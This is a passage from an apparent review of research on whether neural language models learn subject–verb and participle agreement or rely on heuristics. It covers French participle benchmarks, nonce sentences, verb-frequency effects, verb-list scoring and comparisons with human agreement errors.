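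Adding this heuristic reduces the zero-heuristic group from 3,149 items to 987. It solves the other 2,162, or 69% of the original group, about five points less than the 74.1% that the Transformer scored in 2021. The Transformer's result looked impressive at the time because the four earlier heuristics scored 0% on that group by construction.

The remaining 987 items are better evidence because all five heuristics fail on them. The Transformer still gets about three quarters of them right (73.8% in one of the paper's tables and 76.1% in another). An invented example is "ce matin les lettres de la reine que le facteur a apportées" ("this morning the letters from the queen that the postman has brought"). The first noun, the last noun, the noun before "que", the auxiliary and most of the words are singular, but the participle is plural.

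### When nearly every hard item is plural

In the follow-up, 94% of the participle items that all five heuristics solve are singular, and 99% of those that none solves are plural. Any model biased towards the singular will therefore do worse on the harder groups, regardless of its syntactic ability. The follow-up's Transformer is right on 99.2% of all singular items and 86.2% of all plural ones. Its score on the zero-heuristic group is about 24 points below its score on the easiest group, but about 11 points below its average for plurals. Much of the apparent effect of difficulty may be an effect of grammatical number.

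Because of this imbalance, the opposite heuristic, "plural if any noun is plural", would also solve practically the whole zero-heuristic group, since a plural participle always has a plural antecedent somewhere before it. This heuristic was not among the five tested, but the singular items provide evidence against it. At least one of the five heuristics fails on about 14,000 singular items, so nearly all of these must contain a misleading plural word. The Transformer gets only about 360 singular items wrong in total, so it clearly doesn't choose the plural whenever a plural word appears.

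Some of the Transformer's errors on plurals may also reflect how French people write. In colloquial French this agreement is optional, and the participle often stays in the masculine singular. Li and colleagues found 10,377 examples of the construction in their training text, of which 10% broke the rule. Native speakers also differ in their judgments of participle agreement. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025), a set of French minimal pairs from Quebec, includes judgments from twelve students who chose the grammatical sentence in each pair. On the 97 pairs that test participle agreement, an average of 86.5% of the votes matched the majority choice, compared with 96.1% on pairs that test the choice between the endings "-é" and "-er". *Indeterminacy in L1 French grammars* (Ayoun, 2022), a study of 168 adult native speakers, also starts from the observation that speakers have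 persistent difficulty with agreement. Nobody has reported how people do on the 987 hardest items, so it is hard to know how far below human performance the Transformer's score is.

### The same method on subject–verb agreement

The follow-up also applied the five heuristics to 27,582 French sentences in which an object relative clause separates a subject from its verb, as in the French for "the cats that Noûr likes play in the garden".

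| | Participle and object | Subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| Last noun | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| Last word marked for number | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| Majority number | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| Noun before "que" | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| LSTM | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| Items that no heuristic solves | 987 | 269 |
| LSTM on those items | 40.2% | 74.7% |
| Transformer on those items | 73.8% or 76.1% | 94.1% |

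The evidence for syntax is stronger for subject-verb agreement than for participles. The Transformer beats the best heuristic by seven points and gets 94.1% of the items right where all five heuristics fail. As with the participles, almost all of these items (96%) are plural. The subject is on average 11 words from its verb, about twice the distance between antecedent and participle, so distance does not explain why participles are harder. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason may be frequency. Nearly every training sentence contains a subject and verb that agree, but only 0.35% contain the participle construction.

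They also tested which words the Transformer uses by blocking its direct access to some of them when it predicts the participle or verb. Hiding "que" reduced participle accuracy from 94.6% to 78.8% overall, and from 73.8% to 30.8% on the zero-heuristic group. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell less, from 98.9% to 96.7% overall and from 94.1% to 89.3% on the zero-heuristic group. They conclude that the Transformer handles the two kinds of agreement by different mechanisms, as grammatical theory would predict, because a participle gets its number through "que" and a verb does not.

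This result is better evidence of which words matter than of whether the model uses a rule or a heuristic, because the grammatical rule and the noun-before-"que" heuristic both need "que". Hiding the antecedent together with its determiners and adjectives is more informative. On the 987 participle items where the noun before "que" gives the wrong number, this cut accuracy to 33.1%, which suggests that the model had been using the right noun. But the antecedent and its modifiers may be the only plural words in many of these sentences, so hiding them would also hurt a model that was just looking for a plural.

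It is also uncertain whether the mechanisms are separate. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this overlap in large language models. The two findings are compatible if the same units can draw information from different words.

### Two nouns joined by "and"

Sorting can only find cases that are already in the test. In *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, An, Qian and colleagues (2019) instead wrote sentences to defeat a heuristic they suspected their models of using. The subject of each sentence was two nouns joined by "and", as in "the door and the window are". Both nouns here are singular, so copying the number of either one, or counting singulars and plurals, gives the wrong verb. Copying the head noun's number doesn't work either, because the phrase has no single head noun and gets its number from "and".

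They tested five English and four French networks, most of them LSTMs, and some of which had learned from parsed text. For each opening they measured the "plural expectation", which comes to

log₂ [P(are | opening words) / P(is | opening words)]

A positive value means that the model prefers the plural. Only one of the five English models, an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, preferred the plural after "the door and the window". Three of the others had learned from the Penn Treebank, where 213 of the 220 subjects of this type take a plural verb, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the result. Three of the four French models preferred the plural. In both languages the preference grew with the number of plural nouns, and the later noun affected it more than the earlier one. For people, neither the number of plural nouns nor their order should matter much when "and" joins them.

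An and colleagues saw that a model could produce this pattern with a "bag of features" heuristic, which predicts a plural verb after two nouns with "and" between them, and does so more strongly if the nouns are plural. They therefore placed the same words in two contexts. After "I think that", the two nouns form one subject. After "I fixed", the first noun is the object of "fixed" and the second begins a new clause, as in "I fixed the door and the window is still broken". The table also includes the predictions of the nearest-noun heuristic.

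| Opening words | Correct verb | Plural after "and" | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| I think that the door and the window | are | are | is |
| I think that the doors and the window | are | are | is |
| I fixed the door and the window | is | are | is |
| I fixed the doors and the window | is | are | is |

After "I fixed", all nine models preferred the plural when the second noun was plural, and all but one preferred the singular when it was singular. The exception, a French LSTM trained on half a million words, failed when the first noun was plural and the second singular. An and colleagues call this a striking success. It rules out a bag of features that ignores context, but not the nearest-noun heuristic, which also gets every "I fixed" item right. A model has to pass in both contexts to rule out both heuristics, and only two of the five English models preferred the plural after "I think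 that the door and the window". Three of the four French models did, and the same three switched to the singular in the other context. The French results are therefore stronger evidence for sensitivity to structure than the English ones.

Even those three models could be relying on a keyword. The first context contains "that" (or "que") and the second does not, so a model could predict a plural verb after "that" and otherwise match the verb to the nearest noun. Sentences such as "I think the door and the window are open", which need a plural verb but do not contain "that", would help test this.

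All nine models failed when the verb came first. "What are the door" needs "and" plus another noun to become a grammatical question about two things, while "what is the door and the window" is ungrammatical. A model that uses the verb's number to predict the subject should find "and" more probable after "what are the door" than after "what is the door". None showed a significant difference. The English test is imperfect because "what are the door" can also continue with "handles made of", but French doesn't form compounds that way, and the French models failed too. Training on parsed sentences gave no clear advantage in any of these experiments. The models date from 2019, and none is a Transformer.

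### Designing a test with known heuristics

A test designer can apply the grouping method to any suite, including new ones. An, Jiang and colleagues, in *BLM-AgrF*, describe a French agreement dataset on which a system should succeed only if it detects the underlying structure. Bladier, Deulofeu and Nasr, in *SyntaxGym pour le français*, a 2026 paper, present hand-checked French minimal pairs and results for sixteen models. Running heuristics on such items would show how many of them really require structure. The French experiments suggest the following procedure:

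1. Write each heuristic as a program and run it on every item. Include "always singular", "plural if any noun is plural", and heuristics that use a keyword from the construction, such as "que".
2. Record which heuristics solve each item as well as how many. Five heuristics give up to 32 combinations, and a model's scores on these can identify the heuristic that it resembles.
3. Report the size of each group, and the model's accuracy on singular and plural items within it.
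4. Add items until the hardest group contains enough of both numbers. For the French participles, this means more singular antecedents surrounded by plural nouns.
5. Test the model on shuffled versions of the same items.
6. Put the same string of words into contexts that require different verb forms, and give a model credit only if it gets both right.
7. When someone proposes a new heuristic, run it on the hardest group first. If it does as well there as the model, the group no longer separates the two, and the test needs new items.

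## Separating word frequency and co-occurrence from the rule

The heuristics discussed so far rely mostly on the position of nouns or the number of plural words, but a model can also get the verb right from what it has learned about particular words. Gulordava and colleagues give the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. A model that has seen "bark" more often with "dogs" than with "neighbourhood" can choose the plural verb without identifying the subject. A model may also prefer whichever form of a verb is more common in its training text.

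This second preference can favour either the singular or the plural, depending on the verb. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* lists how often verb forms occur in The Pile, a large collection of training text. "Is" occurs 2.5 times as often as "are", but "avoid" occurs about 22 times as often as "avoids", probably because "avoid" is also the infinitive. The plural form is more common for all fifteen verbs on the list other than "be". A model that follows frequency will therefore lean towards the singular on a test with "is" and "are", and towards the plural on a test with ordinary verbs.

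### Nonce sentences in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues tested LSTM language models on grammatical but meaningless "nonce" sentences so that the models could not rely on familiar word combinations. They started with sentences from Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian treebanks in which at least three words separate two words that must agree in number. For each sentence, a program made nine nonce versions by replacing every content word with a random word of the same class and grammatical form, leaving function words such as "the" and "for" unchanged. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model had to assign a higher probability to "finds" than to "find".

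The models were trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each language. The table gives accuracy on the original sentences, then on the nonce versions.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| More frequent form | 54.6% / 54.1% | 65.9% / 42.5% | 67.8% / 63.1% | 60.2% / 54.0% |
| 5-gram model | 63.9% / 52.8% | 63.4% / 43.4% | 72.1% / 61.7% | 73.5% / 56.8% |
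| LSTM with a five-word window | 81.8% / 78.0% | 70.2% / 58.2% | 90.9% / 77.5% | 91.5% / 85.7% |
| Full LSTM | 92.1% / 85.5% | 81.0% / 74.1% | 94.7% / 80.8% | 96.1% / 88.8% |

The full LSTM's accuracy fell by about 7 points in Italian, English and Russian and by 14 in Hebrew. It was still far more accurate than the 5-gram model, so neither verb frequency nor remembered word sequences can explain most of its success. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively conclude that the networks build abstract grammatical representations.

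However, the English average combines two opposite changes. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement across an embedded clause, as in "the girl the boys like is", fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on agreement between two verbs joined by a conjunction rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Some of the original conjunction sentences were ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" could also be a noun, and the random replacements tended to remove this ambiguity. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement also fell by 21 points in Hebrew, but by less than one point in Italian. The averages imply that only about 25 of the original English sentences tested subject–verb agreement, so the size of the English drop is uncertain, but it is much larger than the 7-point drop in the English average.

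The LSTM with a five-word window is also a strong baseline. On nonce sentences, the full LSTM beat it by 16 points in English and 7.5 in Italian, but by only about 3 in Hebrew and Russian. The two words that had to agree were on average only 3.6 to 4.5 words apart, so the first was often still inside the window. In some constructions, a word between them carries the same number marking. In the Italian for "a useless but at least festive and youthful film", each adjective is singular, so a model can get the number of the last one right by copying it from the adjective before.

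Gulordava and colleagues also gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who read each one up to the missing word and chose between its singular and plural forms. People were right on 94.5% of the originals and 88.4% of the nonce versions, a drop of 6.1 points compared with 6.6 for the LSTM. They also tended to have trouble with the same sentences as the LSTM.

Some of these errors are reasonable readings of a strange sentence. One nonce phrase translates word for word as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian". The adjective should be singular, because in the original sentence the word in its position described the first noun. Both the people and the model preferred the plural, as if the rules were pedestrian. Meaning normally helps a reader decide which words group together, so removing it can lower the score of someone who knows the rule.

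Nonce sentences keep the word order of the originals. Replacing "dogs in the neighbourhood" with "ideas in the shuttle" removes the link between dogs and barking, but the subject is still the first noun. A high nonce score, such as the Transformer's on the French participles, is therefore evidence against reliance on word associations, but not against a positional heuristic combined with information about which nouns are plural.

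### BERT and people on meaningless sentences

Goldberg had reported that BERT did fairly well on the English nonce sentences. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested sentence types separately. They filled nine of Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates with random words, making 10,000 sentences for each. Any noun between the subject and verb was an attractor. BERT did nearly as well on these sentences as on meaningful ones when the subject and verb were in the same clause with no noun between them, but its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing when there was an attractor.

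BERT also did badly on one type of sentence without an attractor, nonce versions of "the boy knows the girls play". Lasri and colleagues suspected that it was parsing the last three words as a noun phrase, as in "the boy knows the mathematics lessons". When they added "that" after the first verb, which rules out this parse, accuracy recovered.

Lasri and colleagues then took natural Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word at a time. In sentences with attractors, replacing the verb or nearby words often lowered accuracy considerably, even though those nearby words usually belonged to a phrase that should not affect agreement. Replacing the subject had little effect. BERT also often did better on sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text, than on Marvin and Linzen's constructed ones. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on heuristics tied to particular words,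 some of which it may have memorised.

The meaninglessness of the nonce sentences may not explain the whole drop in accuracy with attractors. In Marvin and Linzen's original set, the two nouns have the same number in half the sentences, while in the nonce set they always differ. If a model scores 85% on the original set and gets all the matching sentences right, it gets only 70% of the mismatched ones right. The nonce score should then be compared with 70% rather than 85%.

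*Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people also depend on meaning. It used the same nine sentence types, with 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless items for each. The analysis covered 270 people, who saw both members of a minimal pair and chose the more acceptable one. They made more errors on meaningless sentences of every type except the simplest, such as "the author laughs". The drop in accuracy tended to be largest in sentences with an attractor, but it was also substantial in complex sentences without one.

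BERT's pattern was similar, but attractors generally lowered its accuracy more than people's. People had more trouble than BERT with verbs inside an object relative clause, such as "like" in "the author that the mechanics like smiles", where the subject is right next to the verb. Across the nine types, human accuracy accounted for 61% of the variation in BERT's accuracy on meaningful sentences and 65% on meaningless ones. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only nine data points. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 90% for the 61% figure.

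People also score lower on nonsense sentences, so a lower score alone does not show that a model lacks the rule. A drop larger than people's is more informative. Lasri and colleagues interpret BERT's larger drop as a sign that it may depend more on words near the verb.

### Retraining BERT with altered verb frequencies

Nonce tests change the sentences a model sees after training. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, changed the training text itself. They began with three hypotheses about how BERT might choose a verb form:

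| Hypothesis | Subject and verb never seen together | Effect of word frequency | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised symbolic learner | No loss of accuracy | None | Makes no errors |
| Item-specific learner | Poor accuracy | Strong | The pair is rare or missing |
| Symbolic learner with noisy observations | Good accuracy | Worse on rare words | Misjudges the number of the subject or verb |

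The item-specific learner works like a lookup table of word combinations. Like a 5-gram model, it has no category for "plural". The noisy symbolic learner has the rule that subject and verb must agree in number, but may fail to identify a rare word as plural.

Wei and colleagues trained their own copies of BERT on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia so that they could count exactly what was in the training data. They tested these models on 23,298 natural sentences and on about 7.5 million nonce sentences that combined 200 nouns and 336 verbs with 56 contexts. In the nonce sentences, only the subject showed which verb form was correct. Every individual word had occurred in training, but some subject-verb pairs had never occurred in the same training sentence. The table shows error rates for pairs that had and had not occurred together.

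| Procedure | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonce, seen | Nonce, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| More frequent subject–verb pair | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

BERT's error rate rose by only 2 points on nonce sentences and 5.5 points on natural ones when the pairs were unseen. This is strong evidence against a pure lookup table, which would have to guess on those pairs. But frequency had a large effect. On nonce sentences, BERT was wrong only 2.2% of the time when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the other form, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. By the formula used earlier for attractors, the 62.5% error rate means that BERT followed frequency on at least a quarter of those items.

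A common verb form is usually also common relative to its alternative, so these results can't separate the effect of absolute frequency from that of relative frequency. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back controlled numbers of them and trained BERT again. In one set of runs, the singular and plural forms of each verb were equally common, with between one and 10,000 examples of each form. Errors declined steadily as the number of examples grew. In another set, they fixed the frequency of one form at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other from one to 10,000. Errors on the fixed-frequency form rose as the competing form became more common.

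They then used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. One probe used the activity at the missing verb to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. The other predicted whether a given verb form was singular or plural.

When both forms of a verb were equally rare, the second probe made many errors. The two probes' errors together came close to BERT's error rate on agreement, as the noisy symbolic hypothesis predicts. BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn its number, although in principle one sentence such as "all of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is plural. When one form was much more common than the other, the second probe could still identify the number of the rarer form, but BERT often chose the more common one. The noisy symbolic hypothesis does not explain these errors.

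Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but can fail to overcome a strong preference for a common verb form. They leave open whether frequency overrides the rule in such cases or BERT has no rule for those verbs.

A toy model, not from their paper, shows how one might tell these apart. Suppose a model multiplies the frequency ratio of the two verb forms by a factor R in favour of the form that agrees with the subject. With R = 20 and the counts from The Pile, it gets "the editor avoids" wrong, because "avoid" is 22 times as common. It gets "the editor knows" right, because "know" is only 12 times as common as "knows". The odds of a plural verb are

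R × f(plural) / f(singular) with a plural subject, and f(plural) / (R × f(singular)) with a singular one,

where f is the frequency of a form. The first is R² times the second, whatever the frequencies are. If frequency merely overrides the rule, changing the subject from singular to plural should shift the odds by the same factor for balanced and unbalanced verbs. If there is no rule for the unbalanced verbs, it should hardly shift them at all. Accuracy can't reveal this, because the model may choose the same form both times.

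The three hypotheses are also mainly about words, not sentence structure. In the nonce examples Wei and colleagues print, such as "the sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", the subject is the first noun. A model that distinguished singular from plural words and always matched the verb to the first noun would also do well on unseen pairs and make errors on rare verbs. The experiment shows that BERT has something like a general category of number, but it provides less evidence about how BERT finds the noun whose number it uses.

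Two recent benchmarks build word frequency into their tests. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests agreement with rare words, placing the subject either next to the verb or apart from it. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) groups minimal pairs into bands by the average frequency of their content words. It compares bands only within one model and training corpus, because word counts are not comparable across corpora of different sizes.

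### Which verbs the test scores

If accuracy depends on the verb, the score depends on which verbs the tester chose. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman and colleagues define the two scores mentioned earlier, one weighting all verbs equally and the other weighting them by the probabilities the model assigns them.

Let c be the words around the missing verb and L a large set of verbs. For each verb v in L, let v₊ be the form that agrees with the subject and v₋ the form that doesn't. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the model prefers the correct form:

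EW = (1/|L|) × Σ 1[P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model-weighted score is the share of probability that goes to correct forms:

MW = Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)]

Suppose that only "be" and "exist" can follow "the keys to the cabinet". The probabilities below are invented, but they give the same scores as the example in the paper:

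| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Prefers the correct form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.60 | is: 0.10 | yes |
| exist | exist: 0.10 | exists: 0.20 | no |

The model scores 100% on a test that uses only "be". Its equally weighted score is 1/2 = 0.5, because it gets one of the two verbs wrong. Its model-weighted score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.7, which is the chance that a verb drawn from the model's probabilities is correct.

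The model-weighted score also depends on how confident the model is. If a model gives the correct form 51% of the probability in every pair, its equally weighted score is perfect but its model-weighted score is only 0.51. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects the model's confidence as well as how much worse it does on unlikely verbs.

Newman and colleagues began with 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were single tokens for a given model, which left between 980 and 1,265. These are some of their results for a large version of BERT and for the largest GPT-2, where "usual" means the original test with its short list of verbs:

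| Sentence type | BERT: usual | BERT: EW | BERT: MW | GPT-2: usual | GPT-2: EW | GPT-2: MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| In a sentential complement | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Across an object relative | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BLiMP | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

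The equally weighted score is almost always lower than the usual one, so the short list overestimates how general the models' ability is. Scores fell by up to 40% for verbs to which the models assigned very low probability in context. By contrast, Newman and colleagues cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that accuracy did not correlate with the noun's frequency.

Testing a short list of verbs can also underestimate a model. In "the senators that the skater [blank] are young", the usual test used "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got "like" wrong. But it gave the highest probabilities to "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it inflected all of these correctly.

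Some apparent agreement errors may occur because a verb form is also a noun. Newman and colleagues note that GPT-2's predictions use only the words before the verb, and that "the officer experience" could be the start of "the officer experience is overwhelming". The model can therefore give "experience" a high probability as a noun without breaking the agreement rule. The equally weighted scores are lowest in sentential complements, the type for which Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau suspected a similar confusion with noun phrases. Ambiguity may explain part of the low score even for BERT, whose input includes the full stop, because "The mechanics knew the officer experience" is a possible sentence with "experience" as a noun. Researchers who use a large verb list need to check it for forms that are also nouns.

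### How co-occurrence can help a network find the subject

Co-occurrence is a cue that a tester has to remove, but Hobbs and McCoy propose that it may also help a learner discover the rule. In "the dog on the couch barks", a learner that has often seen "dog" and "bark" together can infer that "barks" belongs with "dog" and not with "couch". After many such examples, it could learn where in the sentence the verb's related noun appears, and then apply this to new words. They call this collocational bootstrapping.

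They tested the idea on small Transformers trained on artificial English with 40 nouns and 40 verbs. Each training set had 12,000 sentences, and all the nouns in a sentence had the same number, so the structural rule, the nearest-noun heuristic and the first-noun heuristic fitted every one. What varied was how well a verb predicted its subject. The probability of a verb's r-th most likely subject was proportional to

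1 / r^α

With α = 0, all 30 permitted subjects of a verb were equally likely, at about 3% each. The most likely subject had a probability of about 41% with α = 1.4 and about 83% with α = 3. Nouns in prepositional phrases were always equally likely, so at higher values of α only the subject was strongly linked to the verb. For each verb, 10 more nouns never appeared in a training sentence with it, so they could be used for testing.

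Every test sentence had the form [PP Det N PP V], described earlier, in which the subject stands between two prepositional phrases. "Seen" means the nouns had appeared with the verb in training, and "match" means all the nouns have the same number.

| Condition | Example | Low α (varied subjects) | α ≈ 1.4 | High α (predictable subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, match | near the fisher the bridger near the miner listens | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
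| Unseen, match | near the crafter the twirler near the singer lassos | high | high | lower |
| Seen, mismatch | by the protectors the trader by the teachers trades | poor | high | near 100% |
| Unseen, mismatch | by the climbers the driver by the writers hunts | poor | near 100% | poor |

With varied subjects, the networks learned that any singular noun can go with any singular verb, but nothing indicated which noun the verb should agree with, so they failed when the nouns differed in number. With very predictable subjects, they succeeded on such sentences if they had seen the subject and verb together before. They failed on unseen combinations, which suggests that they relied on remembering pairs such as "trader" and "trades". They chose the right noun and extended the pattern to new combinations only when subjects were moderately predictable. The networks with the most predictable subjects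 would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only seen pairs.

Success in the hardest condition rules out the nearest-noun heuristic, the first-noun heuristic, and memory for particular pairs. A network using the second-noun shortcut described earlier would still pass, so the experiment shows that co-occurrence can lead a network to the right position but does not show that the network learned a structural rule.

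Hobbs and McCoy then analysed 2.8 million subject–verb pairs in speech to English-speaking children. For the 100 most common verbs, the best-fitting α was 1.43, very close to the best value for the networks. They caution against giving this match much weight, because their artificial language had a tiny vocabulary, too many prepositional phrases before the verb and no past-tense verbs. They also note that both children and networks trained on speech to children make attraction errors, so a favourable α is evidently not enough for reliable agreement.

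### Invented nouns learned from pictures

Even if a subject and verb never appear together in the training text, each word may be familiar from other sentences. A model trained on "driver" with "is" and "drivers" with "are" may have learned each noun's number from the words around it. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra removed this evidence by teaching models invented nouns whose number was shown only in pictures. They used the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept both images and text.

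They added two new words, written here as "wug" and "wugs", as single tokens whose spelling the models could not see. Training changed only the vectors that represent these words. In the picture condition, an image showed either one or two imaginary creatures with a caption such as "look at the wug" or "look at the wugs". The captions were otherwise identical, so the text did not indicate the number. The text condition had no images, and the wording indicated the number, as in "one wug" and "several wugs".

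The test sentences had the invented noun as the subject, followed by zero to three prepositional phrases whose nouns (the attractors) all had the opposite number. Both models scored above chance at every number of attractors, whether the invented noun came from pictures or text. Accuracy fell with more attractors and was lower than with real nouns. In the picture condition, the smaller model averaged 74.4%. It scored 67.4% when Studdiford and Misra used a different creature and 69.5% when they used pink blobs on a white background. The nearest-noun heuristic would average 25%, because it is right only when there are no attractors.

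During training, the models' vector for "wug" moved towards those of real singular nouns, and the vector for "wugs" towards those of real plurals. Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra had also located parts of the models' internal activity that affect the verb's number. Changing this activity generally pushed the verb towards the other number for invented nouns too, with no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and those learned from text.

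The new words had never appeared with a number-marked verb in the picture condition, so co-occurrence with verbs can't explain the result. The models must have connected the new words to a category of number they had already learned from other words. This may have been easier because these models use the same vector to represent a word as input and to predict it as output, so training "wug" to be a likely word for a picture of one creature also changes how the model processes it in a sentence. Whether the method would work in models with separate vectors is uncertain, and Studdiford and Misra leave that question to future work.

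The subject was always the first noun, so the first-noun heuristic would score 100% if given the number of the invented nouns. Combining the two 2026 designs would distinguish this heuristic from the syntactic rule. The subject would be a noun whose number comes only from pictures, placed between two prepositional phrases with nouns of the opposite number.

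## What error patterns and the course of training show

Two models can make the same number of agreement errors but on different sentences, and which sentences a model gets wrong can show which procedure it follows. In "the threat to the president of the company", "of the company" describes the president, and "to the president of the company" describes the threat. "President" is therefore structurally closer to the head noun, "threat", while "company" is closer in word order to the verb that follows.

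The next table gives the error rates of two imaginary models. Model A usually applies the structural rule but copies the number of the last noun on 11% of items. Model B always finds the subject phrase but sometimes takes the number of the wrong noun inside it, with a chance of 10% for an attractor one level down and 1% for an attractor two levels down.

| Words before the verb | Model A | Model B |
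|---|---|---|
| the threat to the president of the company | 0% | 0% |
| the threat to the presidents of the company | 0% | 10% |
| the threat to the president of the companies | 11% | 1% |
| the threat to the presidents of the companies | 11% | 11% |
| Average | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The models have the same average but differ in the two middle rows. A pure nearest-noun heuristic would fail on every sentence whose last noun before the verb has the wrong number, whatever kind of phrase that noun is in. This includes every item in the last two rows. A noisy structural rule like model B's should produce fewer errors when the attractor is more deeply embedded.

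### The human yardstick

People's errors provide a standard of comparison. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) describes the main findings since Bock and Miller's experiment. People make more errors when an attractor is present, and plural attractors mislead them more than singular ones, so people say "the key to the cabinets are" more often than "the keys to the cabinet is".

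Two findings fit the noisy structural rule. Bock and Cutting (1992) found more errors after "the demo tape from the popular rock singers", where the attractor is in a prepositional phrase, than after "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers", where it is deeper, inside a relative clause. Franck and colleagues (2002) used openings like the one about the threat and found that the structurally closer noun caused more errors than the noun next to the verb. One explanation is that the number of a noun inside the subject phrase sometimes spreads upwards to the whole phrase, less often when the noun is deeper.

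Other findings don't fit so well. Haskell and MacDonald (2005) found that people choose a plural verb more often after "the boy or the girls" than after "the boys or the girl". English has no settled rule here, so neither verb is an error. Many linguists place the two nouns at the same depth, so word order seems to matter too. Wagers and colleagues (2009) found interference from a noun outside the subject phrase. In "the musicians who the reviewer praise so highly", the subject of "praise" is "the reviewer", but the plural "musicians" makes the wrong verb easier to read. Wagers and colleagues suggest that readers search their memory for the subject when they reach the verb and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun.

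### Networks that expect relative clauses to be short

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, gave people and LSTMs the same sentences. In their experiment, 384 people read sentence openings from Bock and Cutting and chose between "is" and "are". A third had unlimited time, and the rest had 1.5 seconds. Linzen and Leonard thought hurried people might rely on word order and make errors like a network's. Time pressure raised the error rate moderately but did not change the pattern of errors.

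People again made more errors with plural attractors. The difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses was small, and was significant only in one of the three versions of the experiment and in the pooled results for singular subjects with plural attractors. A model that fails to show this difference in a single experiment therefore does not differ much from people.

Linzen and Leonard trained their LSTMs only to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, like the main network of Linzen and colleagues, so the LSTMs were not language models. They trained 20 networks with 50 units and 20 with 1,000. Of the 32 items, they set aside five, most of which contained rare words. On the rest, the networks made no errors when the two nouns matched in number, and plural attractors misled them more than singular ones. But relative clauses caused many more errors than prepositional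 phrases, the opposite of the human tendency. In the worst condition, the error rate was 24% for the large networks and 30% for the small ones. The nearest-noun heuristic would have failed on every item in that condition, and equally often in both structures.

A second experiment used sentence openings such as "the bird that ate the worms near the trees", with each of the last two nouns either singular or plural. People's error rate depended only on whether "worms" was singular or plural. The networks made very few errors when only "trees" was plural, even though it was the last noun. They made more when only "worms" was plural, and more still when both were. Reversing the order of the two phrases, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms", more than doubled the networks' error rate.

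Linzen and Leonard conclude that closeness to the verb drives the networks' errors, whereas closeness to the subject drives people's. But "trees" had little effect on the networks in either order, so closeness to the verb seems to have mattered only for nouns inside a relative clause.

The researchers propose that the networks had learned to predict short relative clauses. To test this, they lengthened the clause in "the lion that the tigers ate" to "the lion that the hungry tigers ate" and "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". Just before "ate", the next verb should be plural, to agree with "tigers". After "ate", it should be singular, to agree with "lion". As the clause grew longer, the networks made more errors before "ate" and fewer after it, as if the clause had already ended. The nearest-noun heuristic would never produce the errors before "ate", because "tigers" is the last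 noun. The networks evidently used some structure, since they treated the two kinds of phrase differently, but they used a clause's length to estimate where it ended.

### Six human experiments repeated with language models

Arehalli and Linzen repeated six human experiments with language models. They trained five LSTMs on 80 million words of Wikipedia and a million words of the Wall Street Journal, and also tested the smallest GPT-2. For experiments in which people completed sentences, Arehalli and Linzen defined the model's error rate as the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". For experiments that measured reading times, they used surprisal, the −log₂ of a word's probability given the words before it. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

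| Effect in people | LSTMs | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors mislead more than singular ones | yes | yes |
| Prepositional phrases cause more errors than relative clauses | no | no |
| The structurally closer noun misleads more than the last noun | reversed | yes |
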